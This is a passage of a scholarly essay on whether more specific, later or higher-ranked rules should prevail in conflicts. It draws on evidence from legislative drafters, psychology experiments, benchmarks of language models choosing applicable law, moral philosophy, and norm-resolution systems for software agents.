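The best evidence about drafters comes from the United States. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, report interviews with 137 congressional staff, nearly all of them lawyers who work on bills. The staff came from 26 committees and from the two offices of professional drafters that serve the House and the Senate, with an almost even split between the parties. Everyone answered the same 171 questions, many of them about canons in the broad American sense, which covers any principle that judges use to resolve an unclear statute. The answers differed sharply from canon to canon:

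- **Known and used.** Staff knew the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that a federal statute leaves state law in place unless Congress makes clear that it doesn't, and most said it affected their drafting.
- **Unknown as a rule, but accurate.** Few recognised *noscitur a sociis*, the canon that a word takes its meaning from the words around it, but they did write that way.
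- **Known and rejected.** Staff knew that courts assume every provision adds something (the rule against superfluities) and that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute, but they didn't draft accordingly. They didn't consult dictionaries either.
- **Mostly unknown and unused.** Few knew the "clear statement" rules, under which courts read a statute as having certain effects only if Congress spells them out.

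The article's abstract and headings don't mention specificity or date among the canons, so its evidence about lex specialis and lex posterior is indirect. Its most relevant finding is that drafters reject the rule against superfluities, because lex specialis is usually derived from the assumption that a rational legislator enacts nothing pointless. Drafters knowingly repeat themselves, for instance to satisfy political stakeholders.

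This weakens lex specialis less than it seems to, because a drafter can repeat a rule without writing one that can never apply, as with the park signs about dogs. The survey is therefore evidence against judges looking for a hidden difference whenever two provisions overlap, but much weaker evidence against their letting an exception prevail over the rule it contradicts.

There is less support for the assumption that legislators know the existing law. Gluck and Bressman identify Congress's division into committees as an obstacle to reading a statute, or the whole code, as one consistent text. In one of their hypothetical cases, seven committees each drafted a different part of a statute. If the drafters of a new general law never looked at an older special one, their silence about it isn't evidence that they meant to keep or repeal it.

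American legislative staff's unfamiliarity with clear statement rules also raises a problem for doctrines like the one in *Thoburn*, which protects constitutional statutes unless Parliament clearly overrides them. A judge can treat the absence of clear words as evidence that Parliament did not intend an override only if the drafters knew such words were needed. British drafters may know this, but the American results don't show that they do.

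In the second part of Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, which draws on the same interviews, staff repeatedly said that personnel, structure and process drive the details of drafting. A single imagined legislator doesn't have these influences.

The sample may not be representative. Congress had about 650 lawyers in comparable jobs, and those who agreed to an interview may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewees were also older than a comparison group and had attended higher-ranked law schools, although education data were missing for nearly half of both groups. These biases probably make the findings of ignorance more reliable, since other staff are unlikely to know a rule that these lawyers didn't. The findings about use are weaker because they rely on the lawyers' descriptions of their own habits.

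Scholars also dispute whether such evidence bears on legislative intent. Manning (2015) called the findings illuminating but concluded that they leave the basic scepticism about legislative intent unchanged. That seems right about Congress as a whole, since staff habits don't amount to a decision that hundreds of members share. But the interviews are good evidence on whether drafters avoid redundancy.

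### Officials who write regulations

A later survey put 195 questions to officials who draft rules at federal agencies, including seven executive departments. According to *Inside Agency Statutory Interpretation*, it asked about 22 interpretive principles. The six that most respondents used in reading statutes were:

| Principle | Share using it |
|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference (courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute) | 90% |
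| Whole act rule (read a statute as one consistent text) | 89% |
| Ordinary meaning | 87% |
| *Mead* doctrine (a limit on when *Chevron* applies) | 80% |
| *Noscitur a sociis* | 79% |
| Legislative history | 76% |

Neither specificity nor date is among the six. Most of the officials support the whole act rule, which means they read statutes as consistent wholes, but the congressional interviews show that many of the people who draft statutes don't write them that way.

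Researchers could easily add a direct test to either survey. They could show drafters an old special provision and a new general one that doesn't mention it, and ask which they expect a court to apply and which they want it to apply. If most drafters expected the court to apply the special provision, that would be evidence for lex specialis that doesn't depend on their attitude to redundancy.

### Drills, ostriches and Quakers

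Logicians who build specificity into inference usually test their systems on their own intuitions. In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz collected 25 benchmark problems with the answers researchers generally accepted. Elio and Pelletier tested people on versions of some of these problems in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993).

Their main experiment tested reasoning about exceptions. Eighty psychology students read short stories and answered a question about each. In one example, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black & Decker drill is. The accepted answer is the cabinet, since one misplaced drill is no reason to doubt the rule about another. The students gave the accepted answer 58.5 percent of the time and "can't tell" 17.6 percent. In 10 percent of answers, they put the object wherever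 the exception was.

When the story gave the exception's exact location and listed features that the two objects shared, 45 percent of answers followed the rule, compared with 76 percent when it did neither. The students seem to have reasoned by analogy, as lawyers often do when they argue that an exemption for one client should extend to a similar client. Most formal theories of defaults do not account for this kind of reasoning.

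A pilot study tested specificity, again with cover stories in place of the original animals. In the original wording, animals normally don't fly, birds normally do, and ostriches normally don't. In those terms, nearly 90 percent of participants concluded that animals other than birds can't fly, and about as many concluded that birds other than ostriches can. For birds, the narrower rule prevailed over the rule about animals, as lex specialis prescribes.

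Then Elio and Pelletier added that bats are animals and normally fly. This shouldn't affect conclusions about birds, but only 53 percent now concluded that birds other than ostriches can fly, and most of the others concluded that they can't. The researchers couldn't explain this, but suggested that when one subclass breaks its parent's rule, people may expect another to do the same.

The same structure is common in statutes. A council might ban vehicles from a park, allow emergency vehicles, exclude private ambulances from that permission, and then add a separate permission for delivery vans. Lawyers would not think the new clause affected fire engines, but if the pilot result carried over, many ordinary readers would become unsure whether fire engines could still enter.

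People also differed from the theories when neither rule was more specific. Every standard theory leaves open whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist, but half the participants gave an answer, splitting evenly between yes and no. The even split suggests that they had no shared way of breaking the tie, which gives some support to leaving the question open.

Later experiments gave less support to specificity. *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* found that people were willing to chain default rules together, at least to a limited extent, but their answers did not fit the predictions about negative rules and specificity. When a link from the narrower class should have settled the question, people tended to treat it as one more piece of information and left the question open.

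The evidence supports specificity as an ordinary habit in the simplest cases, but gives little support to it as a stable principle. Elio and Pelletier anticipated the objection that logic prescribes how people should reason, and that people who let bats change their minds about birds are making a mistake. Researchers in artificial intelligence had justified these logics by pointing to how well ordinary people handle exceptions, so they can't easily dismiss ordinary people's answers.

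The experiments also differ greatly from legal reasoning. The paper does not report a sample size for the pilot that produced the specificity results. Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers, and they had nothing at stake. The rules described what is typical, whereas norms prescribe conduct, so someone who is unsure whether most birds fly may still be certain that an exemption in a parking notice applies to her.

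### Which version of the law applies

Researchers have tested language models mainly on choosing between old and new law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used China's Civil Code, which replaced a group of older statutes in 2021. A judge deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 will usually need the old law. Comparing dates isn't always enough, though, because there are exceptions, such as when the new law fills a gap.

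The dataset contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. A model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the applicable provisions and the right version of each. The score is the share of correct matches among all provisions that either the model or the court named. If the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law, and the model gets one right but gives the Code's version of the other, it scores 0.5.

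The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In their main comparison, with models set to reason at length, Huang and colleagues drew 100 cases of each kind in each of four rounds. Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old. Citing the Code where the old law governed accounted for 69 to 94 percent of errors, depending on the model, when weighted by the number of provisions in a case. The opposite mistake never accounted for more than 14 percent.

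This is like using the 2005 ban to convict the driver who entered the park in 2004. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause. Given the text of a provision, the models identified its statute with an accuracy of 0.88 to 1.00 on 50 questions, and all scored above 0.80 on 16 questions about when the Code applies to earlier events.

More reasoning rarely helped the models, but a short hint did. Huang and colleagues told them to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, without saying which version of the law to apply. On old-law cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's score, at its highest reasoning setting, rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from about 0.02 to only 0.10–0.13.

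A crude form of lex posterior would explain the models' scores, but other explanations fit equally well. A model may assume that people who ask about the law want current law, or it may have seen the Code cited more often than the statutes it replaced. The hint results suggest that models can override their default, but they come only from old-law cases. A hint that simply pushed models towards older statutes would raise those scores too. To rule that out, we would need scores on new-law cases under the same hint. Huang and colleagues also measured how uncertain four of the models were at words about versions of the law. Uncertainty rose along with accuracy, which is consistent with the hint making models reconsider, but they acknowledge that this measure can't establish it.

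The answer key consists of the provisions that judges cited, so a judge's mistake would count as correct. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

### Repeal, implied repeal and extension

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested whether language models understand how one act of European Union law affects another. They took pairs of acts that the EU's official database links by one of seven relations, including express repeal, implied repeal and extension of validity. A language model then generated 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions from these pairs, about 161 for each relation.

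Without the documents, the seven models answered between 44 and 71 percent of the questions correctly. With both acts in front of them, they scored between 68 and 98 percent. These are the scores with the documents for the three relations closest to lex posterior:

| Model | Implied repeal | Express repeal | Extension of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 85.1% | 75.8% | 90.1% |
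| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.1% | 62.1% | 72.7% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 85.7% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.2% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.5% | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The results suggest that every model did worse on both express and implied repeal than on extension, and that the strongest models did well on all three once they had the texts. Molfetta and colleagues single out implied repeal as a cause of severe drops, citing Llama's 62.1 percent. But Llama got the same score on express repeal, and only Ministral did worse on implied repeal than on express. With about 161 questions per cell, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

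That gives some support to the idea that the canons can be applied from the texts alone, but the test is easier than a judge's task. The database had already identified the two acts and classified the relation between them. A judge facing an implied repeal must first notice the older act and then decide whether the two conflict.

The models' answers also depended heavily on the texts being genuine. Molfetta and colleagues altered the documents, for example by changing dates or the scope of an exception, and told models that they could disregard context that looked misleading. Gemini's score on implied repeal fell from 98.8 to 4.7 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This is only partly a failure of legal reasoning, since a human lawyer with a forged statute and nothing to check it against would also go wrong.

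### Specificity and rank

None of these benchmarks tests specificity or rank separately. Huang and colleagues test only time and suggest other dimensions, such as jurisdiction, for future work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing rank. Its 1,042 questions include some on legal hierarchy, temporal validity and conflicts between norms. But it reports scores by area of law and level of complexity, so the scores don't show how well a model handles hierarchy.

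Their general results are still relevant, because even a model that knows the canons well can't use them to rank a norm that doesn't exist. The 15 models, working without internet access, chose the right option on 58 to 91 percent of the multiple-choice questions. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, only about half the norms the models cited were correct, and some of the rest didn't exist.

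Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain why specificity may be the hardest canon to test. Before applying a consumer statute as the special law, a system must establish that the buyer is a consumer. Special statutes also often adopt modified parts of the general law or refer to several general laws at once, so one statute rarely displaces another entirely. They do not test any system.

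A benchmark could help identify the rule a model uses by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could write two conflicting norms for an invented country, so that no model could have memorised the answer, and ask about the same case repeatedly, each time changing only the dates, the issuing bodies or the breadth of the conditions. If the answer changes with the dates but not with the conditions, the model is relying on date. Researchers could draw the cases from the 27 combinations of verdicts described earlier and give the same cases to drafters and law students.

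## Should more specific moral rules outweigh general duties?

A benchmark could show that people or language models prefer the narrower of two rules, but not that they should. Judges can defend this preference by pointing to a statute, the practice of the courts or the presumed wishes of a legislature. Most moral rules have no such support, yet many have exceptions that seem to work like lex specialis. We shouldn't cut people with knives, but a surgeon may cut a patient who consents, and nobody thinks she has done a small wrong that the benefits of the operation outweigh.

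### Making a general duty more exact

In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson explained how narrow moral rules can be developed from general ones. He argued that deducing a verdict from a principle fails when another principle supports the opposite verdict, and that weighing the two principles can produce a verdict without reasons that others could check. He proposed instead to specify a norm by adding clauses about who should act, when, how, by what means or towards whom, until it is clear what to do. The added clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and following the new norm must still be a way of following the old one.

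Suppose an unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion but refused transfusions in writing last year. The doctor has a duty to respect patients' choices and a duty to save their lives, and here she can't do both. She might specify the second duty more narrowly, as a duty to save the lives of patients who haven't refused the treatment. The two duties would then no longer conflict, so she wouldn't need to rank them.

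If the doctor is right, the narrower norm prevails because it is a better version of the general norm. But she could have specified the first norm instead, as a duty to respect patients' choices unless their lives are at stake. Richardson would have her choose the version that best fits her other beliefs, and critics suspect that this choice still involves weighing the norms against each other. In *Specifying Specification*, Paulo (2016) describes specification as a highly acclaimed method and examines how securely it ties general norms to their applications.

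Richardson's account is also limited to narrow rules that are more exact versions of the general rules they displace. A rule that employees must carry out a certain kind of order is narrower than the duty not to harm anyone, but it isn't a more exact version of that duty.

### Asparagus and napkins

The philosopher John Horty reached a similar preference for specific rules by studying the logic of "ought". Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, sets out his example about table manners, which has three rules:

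1. You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. If your host serves asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers.

A child who knows only rule 1 is right to assume that it covers asparagus. Every meal has details that the rule doesn't mention, and a rule that stopped applying whenever a new detail came up couldn't guide anyone. Once she learns rule 3, she should drop her assumption about asparagus but still use her napkin, since rule 3 conflicts with rule 1 but not with rule 2.

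It is hard to express in logic how a specific rule outweighs a general one. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers, but ought to if you are served asparagus. Many logicians read "you ought to do X" as "you do X in all the best situations". On that reading, nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations, but everybody does in the best situations with asparagus. If one of the best situations included asparagus, it would also be among the best situations with asparagus, so people in it would both use their fingers and not use them. The best situations therefore contain no asparagus, which means your host ought not to serve it, although neither rule forbids that.

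Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. In Delgrande's (2020) logic, more specific rules override less specific ones. This avoids the fallacy, but according to Parent, rule 1 then no longer follows when we assume nothing about the meal. Parent's own solution ranks situations separately by how good and how normal they are. A dinner with asparagus is then unusual without being bad, and a guest who eats the asparagus with her fingers doesn't violate rule 1.

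Horty's example makes a good case for specificity within a single set of related rules. It is weaker evidence about morality, where rules come from many sources and the stakes are higher. Horty treats specificity as only one possible source of priority between rules, alongside others such as authority and reliability.

### Ross and the weight of duties

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross denied that any ordering of rules could tell us what to do. His *What Makes Right Acts Right* (1930) lists several kinds of duty, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, doing good and not injuring others. He calls them prima facie duties, meaning that each makes an act right unless some other feature of the act matters more.

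In Ross's main example, someone could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose. Ross thinks she should prevent the accident. Specificity can't explain this, because each duty can apply without the other, so neither is a special case of the other. Helping takes precedence because it is more of a duty in these circumstances.

Ross didn't think this meant doing whatever produces the most good. If keeping a promise to one person would give that person 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would give someone else 1,001, he would keep the promise. A much larger difference would change his mind, but he offered no principle for how large it must be. He compared judging an act to judging a poem with both beautiful and ugly features, whose overall merit can't be calculated from them. In a passage quoted in *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* (2014), a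 set of lecture slides, he concluded that no general rules can settle how stringent competing duties are, although promises carry a great deal of weight.

Ross thinks the duty not to injure people is generally more stringent than the duty to benefit them, so we shouldn't normally kill one person to keep another alive. But this difference doesn't depend on how many cases each duty covers, since both apply to everyone we could affect.

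Some of Ross's other judgments do look like applications of lex specialis. We should pay our debts before giving to charity, and if we can't help both a benefactor and an enemy, we should help the benefactor. Ross explains the second case by adding up reasons. We have reason to help a benefactor, as we do any human being, and a further reason because he has helped us. This seems a better explanation than specificity, because it also predicts when the narrower duty will lose. If the benefactor wants a lift to the cinema and the enemy is drowning, the debt of gratitude is too small to matter.

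### Dancy's borrowed book

Ross assumed that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something else counts more. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects even this. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you then discover that he stole it from the library, Dancy argues, having borrowed it from him is no reason at all to return it to him. If the same fact can be a reason in one case and not in another, there may be no true moral rules to compare by how specific they are.

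The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an argument in defence of moral principles. An act is wrong because of its other features, such as causing pain, and people who can tell right from wrong must have at least an implicit grasp of the regularities that connect those features with wrongness. Moral principles state these regularities. A particularist can reply that some skills, like recognising a face, don't seem to depend on any rule we could write down.

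Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) answers more directly by modelling reasons as defeasible rules, some of which can switch off others. For example, one rule might be that borrowed things go back to the lender, and another that the first doesn't apply to stolen goods. Having borrowed something is then a reason to return it to the lender in one case but not in the other, as Dancy claims, yet all the rules are general. *Defeaters and Practical Knowledge* likewise concludes that particularists haven't shown that principles play no part in moral knowledge.

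Dancy's example casts doubt on giving more specific moral rules priority, although it doesn't force us to give up moral rules. "Borrowed from a friend who stole it" is a narrower description than "borrowed from a friend", and the extra detail weakens the reason to return the book to the friend. Adding a condition to a rule can add a reason, remove one or do neither, and we can't tell which just from the rule being narrower.

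### An order to empty a tank

Lena works for a chemical firm, and in her contract she agreed to follow her manager's orders about the storage tanks. One evening he orders her to empty a tank into a stream that feeds a village's wells. She knows that this will make people ill. We can write the two rules like this:

- *r*₁: ⇒ harm nobody
- *r*₂: Lena's manager orders her to empty a tank ⇒ empty it

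The first rule, *r*₁, has no conditions, because everyone should always avoid harming people. Any situation that triggers *r*₂ therefore also triggers *r*₁, and most situations trigger only *r*₁. On Poole's definition, the argument from *r*₂ is strictly more specific, so if the more specific argument takes precedence, Lena should poison the wells.

That is clearly wrong, and not only in Lena's case. An unconditional duty is more general than any conditional rule, so the duty not to harm would give way to every conditional rule that conflicted with it. Bobbio feared that constitutional principles would lose their content in this way, and our most basic moral duties are even more general.

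The manager's order has some moral force because Lena agreed to follow such orders. If he had asked her to empty the tank into a treatment plant, it would have been wrong to refuse for no reason. Someone who wants specificity to decide moral conflicts could deny that the order has moral force, but if they set the rule aside only when it leads to harm, they are deciding the case first and classifying the rule afterwards.

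A better answer is that the duty not to harm ranks higher, and that lex specialis applies only between rules of equal rank. Perhaps a firm can't override morality by writing a narrower order, just as a city council can't override a statute by writing a narrower by-law. This gives the right result, but it depends on rank rather than specificity. No constitution ranks moral duties, so we would have to rank them by how much they matter, which is close to what Ross recommended.

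Or we could look for a narrower rule on the other side. "If your manager orders you to empty a tank into drinking water, refuse" is more specific than *r*₂, so Lena must refuse. The firm could then write an even narrower rule about such orders given on Tuesdays. Each side can keep adding details without anyone learning anything new about the wells.

Lena's reason to obey is no stronger on Tuesdays. It should be slightly stronger on the weaker view that narrowness is one reason among several, outweighed here by the harm to the village.

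### Do the legal reasons carry over?

Lawyers have at least four reasons for applying the more specific norm, and they fare differently outside the law.

A legislature that writes an exception presumably intends people to use it. Ross compares basic moral principles to the axioms of geometry, which nobody enacted, so on his view there is no such intention to look for. People who believe that God commands morality can appeal to an author's intention, but they need evidence of what he meant. In Lena's case, her manager gave the order but didn't create the duty not to harm people, so his wishes can't show how far that duty extends.

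Lawyers argue that a special norm would be redundant if the general one always won. This argument also depends on the norm having an author who wouldn't write a useless rule. If a supposed moral rule always loses, we can conclude that it isn't much of a rule. And on Ross's view, even a duty that is outweighed still matters, because it can leave us with something to make up for afterwards.

The International Law Commission defends lex specialis partly on the ground that special norms often suit the circumstances better. This reason doesn't depend on a rule having an author, and it carries over to morality best. A hospital's rule for triage after a train crash probably deserves more trust than "treat everyone equally", because people who know about crashes have thought about what equal treatment requires in one. But that trust depends on whether the rule's writers considered what matters in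 the present case. The firm's rule about tanks is very detailed, but whoever wrote it may have known nothing about the wells.

If everyone applied the narrower rule, we could often foresee what others would do, whereas Ross's weighing of duties leaves much to individual judgment. This matters when people rely on each other. A client tells her lawyer the truth because she expects the lawyer to keep it secret, and many people think the lawyer should do so even when speaking out would do more good.

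Predictability doesn't favour specific rules over broad ones, however, because people who always applied the broader rule would be just as predictable. The client relies on a public rule about lawyers, and she would want it to hold whether or not it was the narrower rule. Unwritten moral rules also lack a fixed wording, so people who disagree about how to state them will disagree about which is narrower.

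### When someone writes the rules down

Two of the four reasons fail because moral rules have no author, so they may still apply to rules that do. Professions write codes of ethics, parents write rules for babysitters, and developers write rules for machines. Richardson later argued that even moral norms can have authors of a sort. Cruft (2023) explains Richardson's account in *Moral powers and the moral community*. Two people first work out together how to respect a right whose content is unclear. Others come to accept their solution, and finally the moral community as a whole ratifies it as a new norm.

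If this is right, some narrow moral rules should prevail over general duties, because the people they bind made them for that purpose. But this process can only settle gaps and conflicts that morality has left open. Morality already forbids a firm to poison a village to save on waste treatment, and the firm's staff can't change that by agreeing among themselves.

When ordinary written rules conflict, knowing what the writer wanted is often enough to decide between them. If a parent writes "no screens" and further down "cartoons on Saturday morning are fine", the babysitter should allow the cartoons. If the parent writes "keep the children safe" and further down "let them play in the garden after lunch", and there is a wasps' nest in the garden, the babysitter should keep them indoors. The garden rule is narrower, but the parent wasn't thinking about wasps when she wrote it.

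The same goes for a machine that follows a written list of instructions. Specificity can help it interpret instructions from a single author by suggesting which exceptions she had in mind. But specificity can't show that she was right to make an exception, or that she had the authority to make one that harms other people. A machine that treated every narrow instruction as an exception would also be easy to misuse, since anyone who could add an instruction could make it as narrow as they liked.

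### Cancelled or overshadowed

Even when the narrower rule should win, it matters what happens to the general duty. Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, distinguish two ways an obligation can stop guiding us. Another obligation **cancels** it by removing its force, as the rule that asparagus should be eaten with the fingers does to the general ban on eating with them. A breach only **overshadows** it, so someone who is already speeding still has a duty to obey the limit and still has to pay the fine.

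Specificity can confuse the two, as van der Torre shows in his doctoral thesis with an example about holiday cottages:

1. There ought to be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it ought to be white.
3. If you have a dog, there ought to be a white fence.

The third rule is an exception to the first, which bans fences, so a dog owner with a white fence has done nothing wrong. The second rule is meant for people who have broken the first. But it also conflicts with the first rule and has a narrower condition, so under a plain specificity test it counts as an exception too. Anybody who put up a fence would then cancel the ban, and nobody could violate it.

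Philosophers discuss a version of the same puzzle in which you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. If the narrower rule cancelled the broader one, someone who murdered gently would have done nothing wrong.

One repair is to stop a more specific rule from overriding a general duty when the rule applies only if the duty has already been violated. Van der Torre finds this ad hoc and gets the same results from the more general principle that violating an obligation does not by itself defeat it. He adds the rule of thumb that if an act could be either a violation or an exception, we should assume it is a violation, so that offenders have fewer chances to excuse themselves.

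When we break a promise to prevent an accident, Ross thinks we no longer have an actual duty to keep it. But he says we never stop recognising the prima facie duty, and he thinks we should make it up to the person we let down. Van der Torre therefore treats the actual duty as cancelled and the prima facie duty as overshadowed. He also points out that preventing the accident doesn't get its priority from having a more specific rule, since we could write down the same two rules and give the promise priority.

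We now have three relations between a narrow rule and a general one, with different consequences:

| Narrow rule | Example | Is the general duty still in force? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exception | Eating asparagus with your fingers | No | You owe nothing, and have no reason to avoid asparagus |
| A rule for people in breach | Painting a forbidden fence white | Yes | You have done wrong, and should at least limit it |
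| A rival duty | Breaking a promise to prevent a disaster | Yes, as a prima facie duty | You should make it up to the person, and avoid causing such conflicts |

The last cell comes from another of van der Torre's examples. A woman has promised to go to a birthday party but doesn't want to, so she deliberately leaves her coffee machine on so that she will have to rush home and turn it off when the party starts. Going home is then the right thing to do, but she was wrong to leave the machine on. The prohibited exception was a fallacy for asparagus because nothing is regrettable about an asparagus dinner, whereas we do have reason to avoid situations in which we must let someone down.

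An outweighed duty also applies again if we fail at the more important one. If the woman stays at home and doesn't turn off the machine, she should at least have gone to the party, because breaking one duty is better than breaking both. Exceptions don't work like this. A dog owner who puts up a green fence has broken the rule about white fences, but the ban on fences still doesn't apply to her.

Logicians usually model lex specialis as creating exceptions to general rules, so its faults as a guide to moral conflicts go beyond giving wrong verdicts. Suppose Lena's manager gave his order because the tank was about to explode and would have killed more people than the poisoned water. Perhaps she should then obey. But if the order were an exception to the duty not to harm, she would have no reason to warn the villagers, and the firm would owe nothing to the people who fell ill. If the duty to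 obey and the duty not to harm instead conflict, she must still warn the villagers, and the firm should compensate those who fell ill.

### Finding the more specific rule

Specificity can settle a moral conflict only if we can tell which rule is more specific before deciding which should win. Lawyers find this hard even with written rules, as with the Brazilian offence that could be a special form of either trespass or coercion. Moral rules have no official text, so we can word the same duty in different ways. A surgeon's permission to cut a consenting patient is an exception to "don't cut people", but it doesn't conflict with "don't cut people against their will".

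The patient's consent and the aim of healing him seem to make the surgeon's case an exception by removing our usual reasons against cutting people. The manager's order removes no reason against poisoning wells. We can sort both cases correctly, and the asparagus case too, by asking whether the added condition removes the reason behind the general duty. This question is about reasons, and we can answer it without counting how many cases each rule covers.

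A defender of specificity could still show that a rule's breadth matters in its own right. This would require pairs of moral rules whose wording people had agreed on before seeing any case, and cases in which the narrower rule should take precedence even though the reasons behind the general duty applied in full and the narrower duty was no weightier. To look for such cases, researchers could have one group decide which rule in each pair is narrower and another group judge what the person ought to do. They could also make a rule narrower by adding an irrelevant detail, like the Tuesdays in the firm's rule, and see whether the second group's verdicts changed.

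Ross could hardly object to this kind of evidence, since he held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. Philosophers who don't trust those convictions would also want an argument that explains why the number of cases a rule covers should matter to the people it affects.

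## How machines that follow written rules use rank, date and specificity

Rules written for machines usually have known authors and dates. A machine may receive many rules from different people, so its designers have to decide how it should resolve conflicts between those rules.

### Programs that share a set of norms

In a multi-agent system, several programs act in the same environment, and their designers often give them norms to follow. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, describe the three canons as the usual heuristics for resolving conflicts between these norms. The system applies the canons repeatedly until no conflict is left.

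The result can depend on where the system starts. Suppose a warehouse manager gives these instructions:

- **Monday:** the cleaning robot must sweep aisle 4 every evening.
- **Tuesday:** no robot may enter aisle 4.
- **Wednesday:** robots may enter every aisle.

If a system that puts date first and deletes the losing norm starts by comparing Monday's and Tuesday's instructions, it deletes Monday's, then deletes Tuesday's because Wednesday's is newer. The robot may then enter the aisle but has no duty to sweep it. If the system starts with Tuesday's and Wednesday's instructions, it deletes only Tuesday's, and the robot must sweep. The problem comes from deleting norms, not from circular precedence, as it did with the three time limits for going to court. A system can avoid it by keeping every norm and ignoring one only while a stronger norm opposes it.

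### A calculus for someone who changes her mind

Other systems rewrite conflicting norms, but Olson and colleagues object that a long chain of edits is hard to maintain. Their calculus records what a person has said and infers from it what she now wants. For example, if your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables," the calculus uses both statements to infer whether she wants help.

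The calculus relies on a principle called deontic inheritance. Write *a* → *b* if doing *a* always involves doing *b*, as cooking vegetables involves cooking. Then:

- **Duties pass upwards.** If you must do *a*, you must do *b*.
- **Bans pass downwards.** If you must not do *b*, you must not do *a*.
- **Options do half of each.** If *b* is optional, nothing more specific is a duty and nothing more general is forbidden.

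The rule for bans follows from the rule for duties. A ban on *b* is a duty not to do *b*. Anyone who avoids *b* also avoids *a*, so there is also a duty not to do *a*. Olson and colleagues write these inferences as defaults, which certain later statements can defeat.

They apply Alf Ross's three shapes of overlap to the acts themselves, and call the conflicts **direct** (the same act), **indirect** (one act is a special case of the other) and **intersecting** (the acts overlap only in part). The circumstances in which the two norms apply must overlap too. The calculus gives these results:

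| Conflict | What your sister says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You must help cook" and "You can't help cook" | Whichever she said later |
| Indirect | "You must cook" and "You can't cook vegetables", in either order | Cook something else |
| Indirect | "You can't cook vegetables", then "You must help cook vegetables" | Help, but the ban still covers other ways of cooking vegetables |
| Indirect | "You must help cook vegetables", then "You can't cook vegetables" | Don't cook vegetables at all |
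| Intersecting | "You must cook vegetables" and "You can't help cook", in either order | Cook them, but not as a helper |

In the second and last rows, the order doesn't matter because you can comply with both statements. Olson and colleagues find that whenever the narrower norm prevails regardless of order, the two norms don't conflict, and that when norms do conflict, the later one prevails. They therefore call lex specialis a "red herring".

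This works well for someone giving instructions in a kitchen, but many legal systems do the opposite when a later general law conflicts with an earlier special one. Under this approach, the Brazilian police trainees would have lost their 80 percent salary. It can also go wrong at home. If a mother tells her lodger that he may always warm the baby's bottle on the cooker, and later says that nobody may use the cooker tonight, then under the calculus he may not warm the bottle, whereas most lodgers would at least ask whether the ban applied to it.

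The argument against lex specialis also depends on whether the act or the circumstances are more specific. In the table, one act is more specific than another. In the asparagus example, both rules concern eating with your fingers, but one applies in more specific circumstances. The calculus treats this as a direct conflict, so a host who states the asparagus rule first and then bans eating with fingers has abolished the exception. If she states both rules at once, the axioms block both conclusions about asparagus. Lex specialis gives the sensible answer in both cases, so it is still useful.

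The calculus also does not detect when several bans together make a duty impossible to fulfil. If your sister says that you must cook, then forbids every dish you could make, each ban on its own is compatible with the duty. Because the calculus compares norms in pairs, it concludes that you must cook and that each dish is forbidden.

Olson and colleagues prove twelve theorems about how the calculus resolves conflicts, but they report no experiments. They were still implementing it in Companion, a system that models human reasoning. The calculus covers one person or institution at a time, so it does not include lex superior, and they leave merging norms from different people and institutions to future work.

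### Software that checks whether businesses comply

Programs that check business procedures against the law need to handle rules from more than one author. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* selected 46 studies of such programs from 5,018 search results. Among the studies that dealt with conflicts between rules, about eight (17.39 percent of the 46) appear to have considered specificity, about four (8.60 percent) rank, and about two (4.34 percent) the date of a law. The figures for specificity and rank are inferred from the order in which the review discusses them.

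For specificity, some languages let the programmer write an exception into a rule, for instance that a bank must check a customer's privileges unless she has gold status. For rank, the programmer states which of two rules is superior, as in defeasible logic. This ordering could also record dates or a lawyer's opinion, so the program uses lex superior only if someone supplies the ranks. For date, one of the two studies gave each norm a period of validity, and the other attached time stamps and checked whether a newer rule had displaced an older one.

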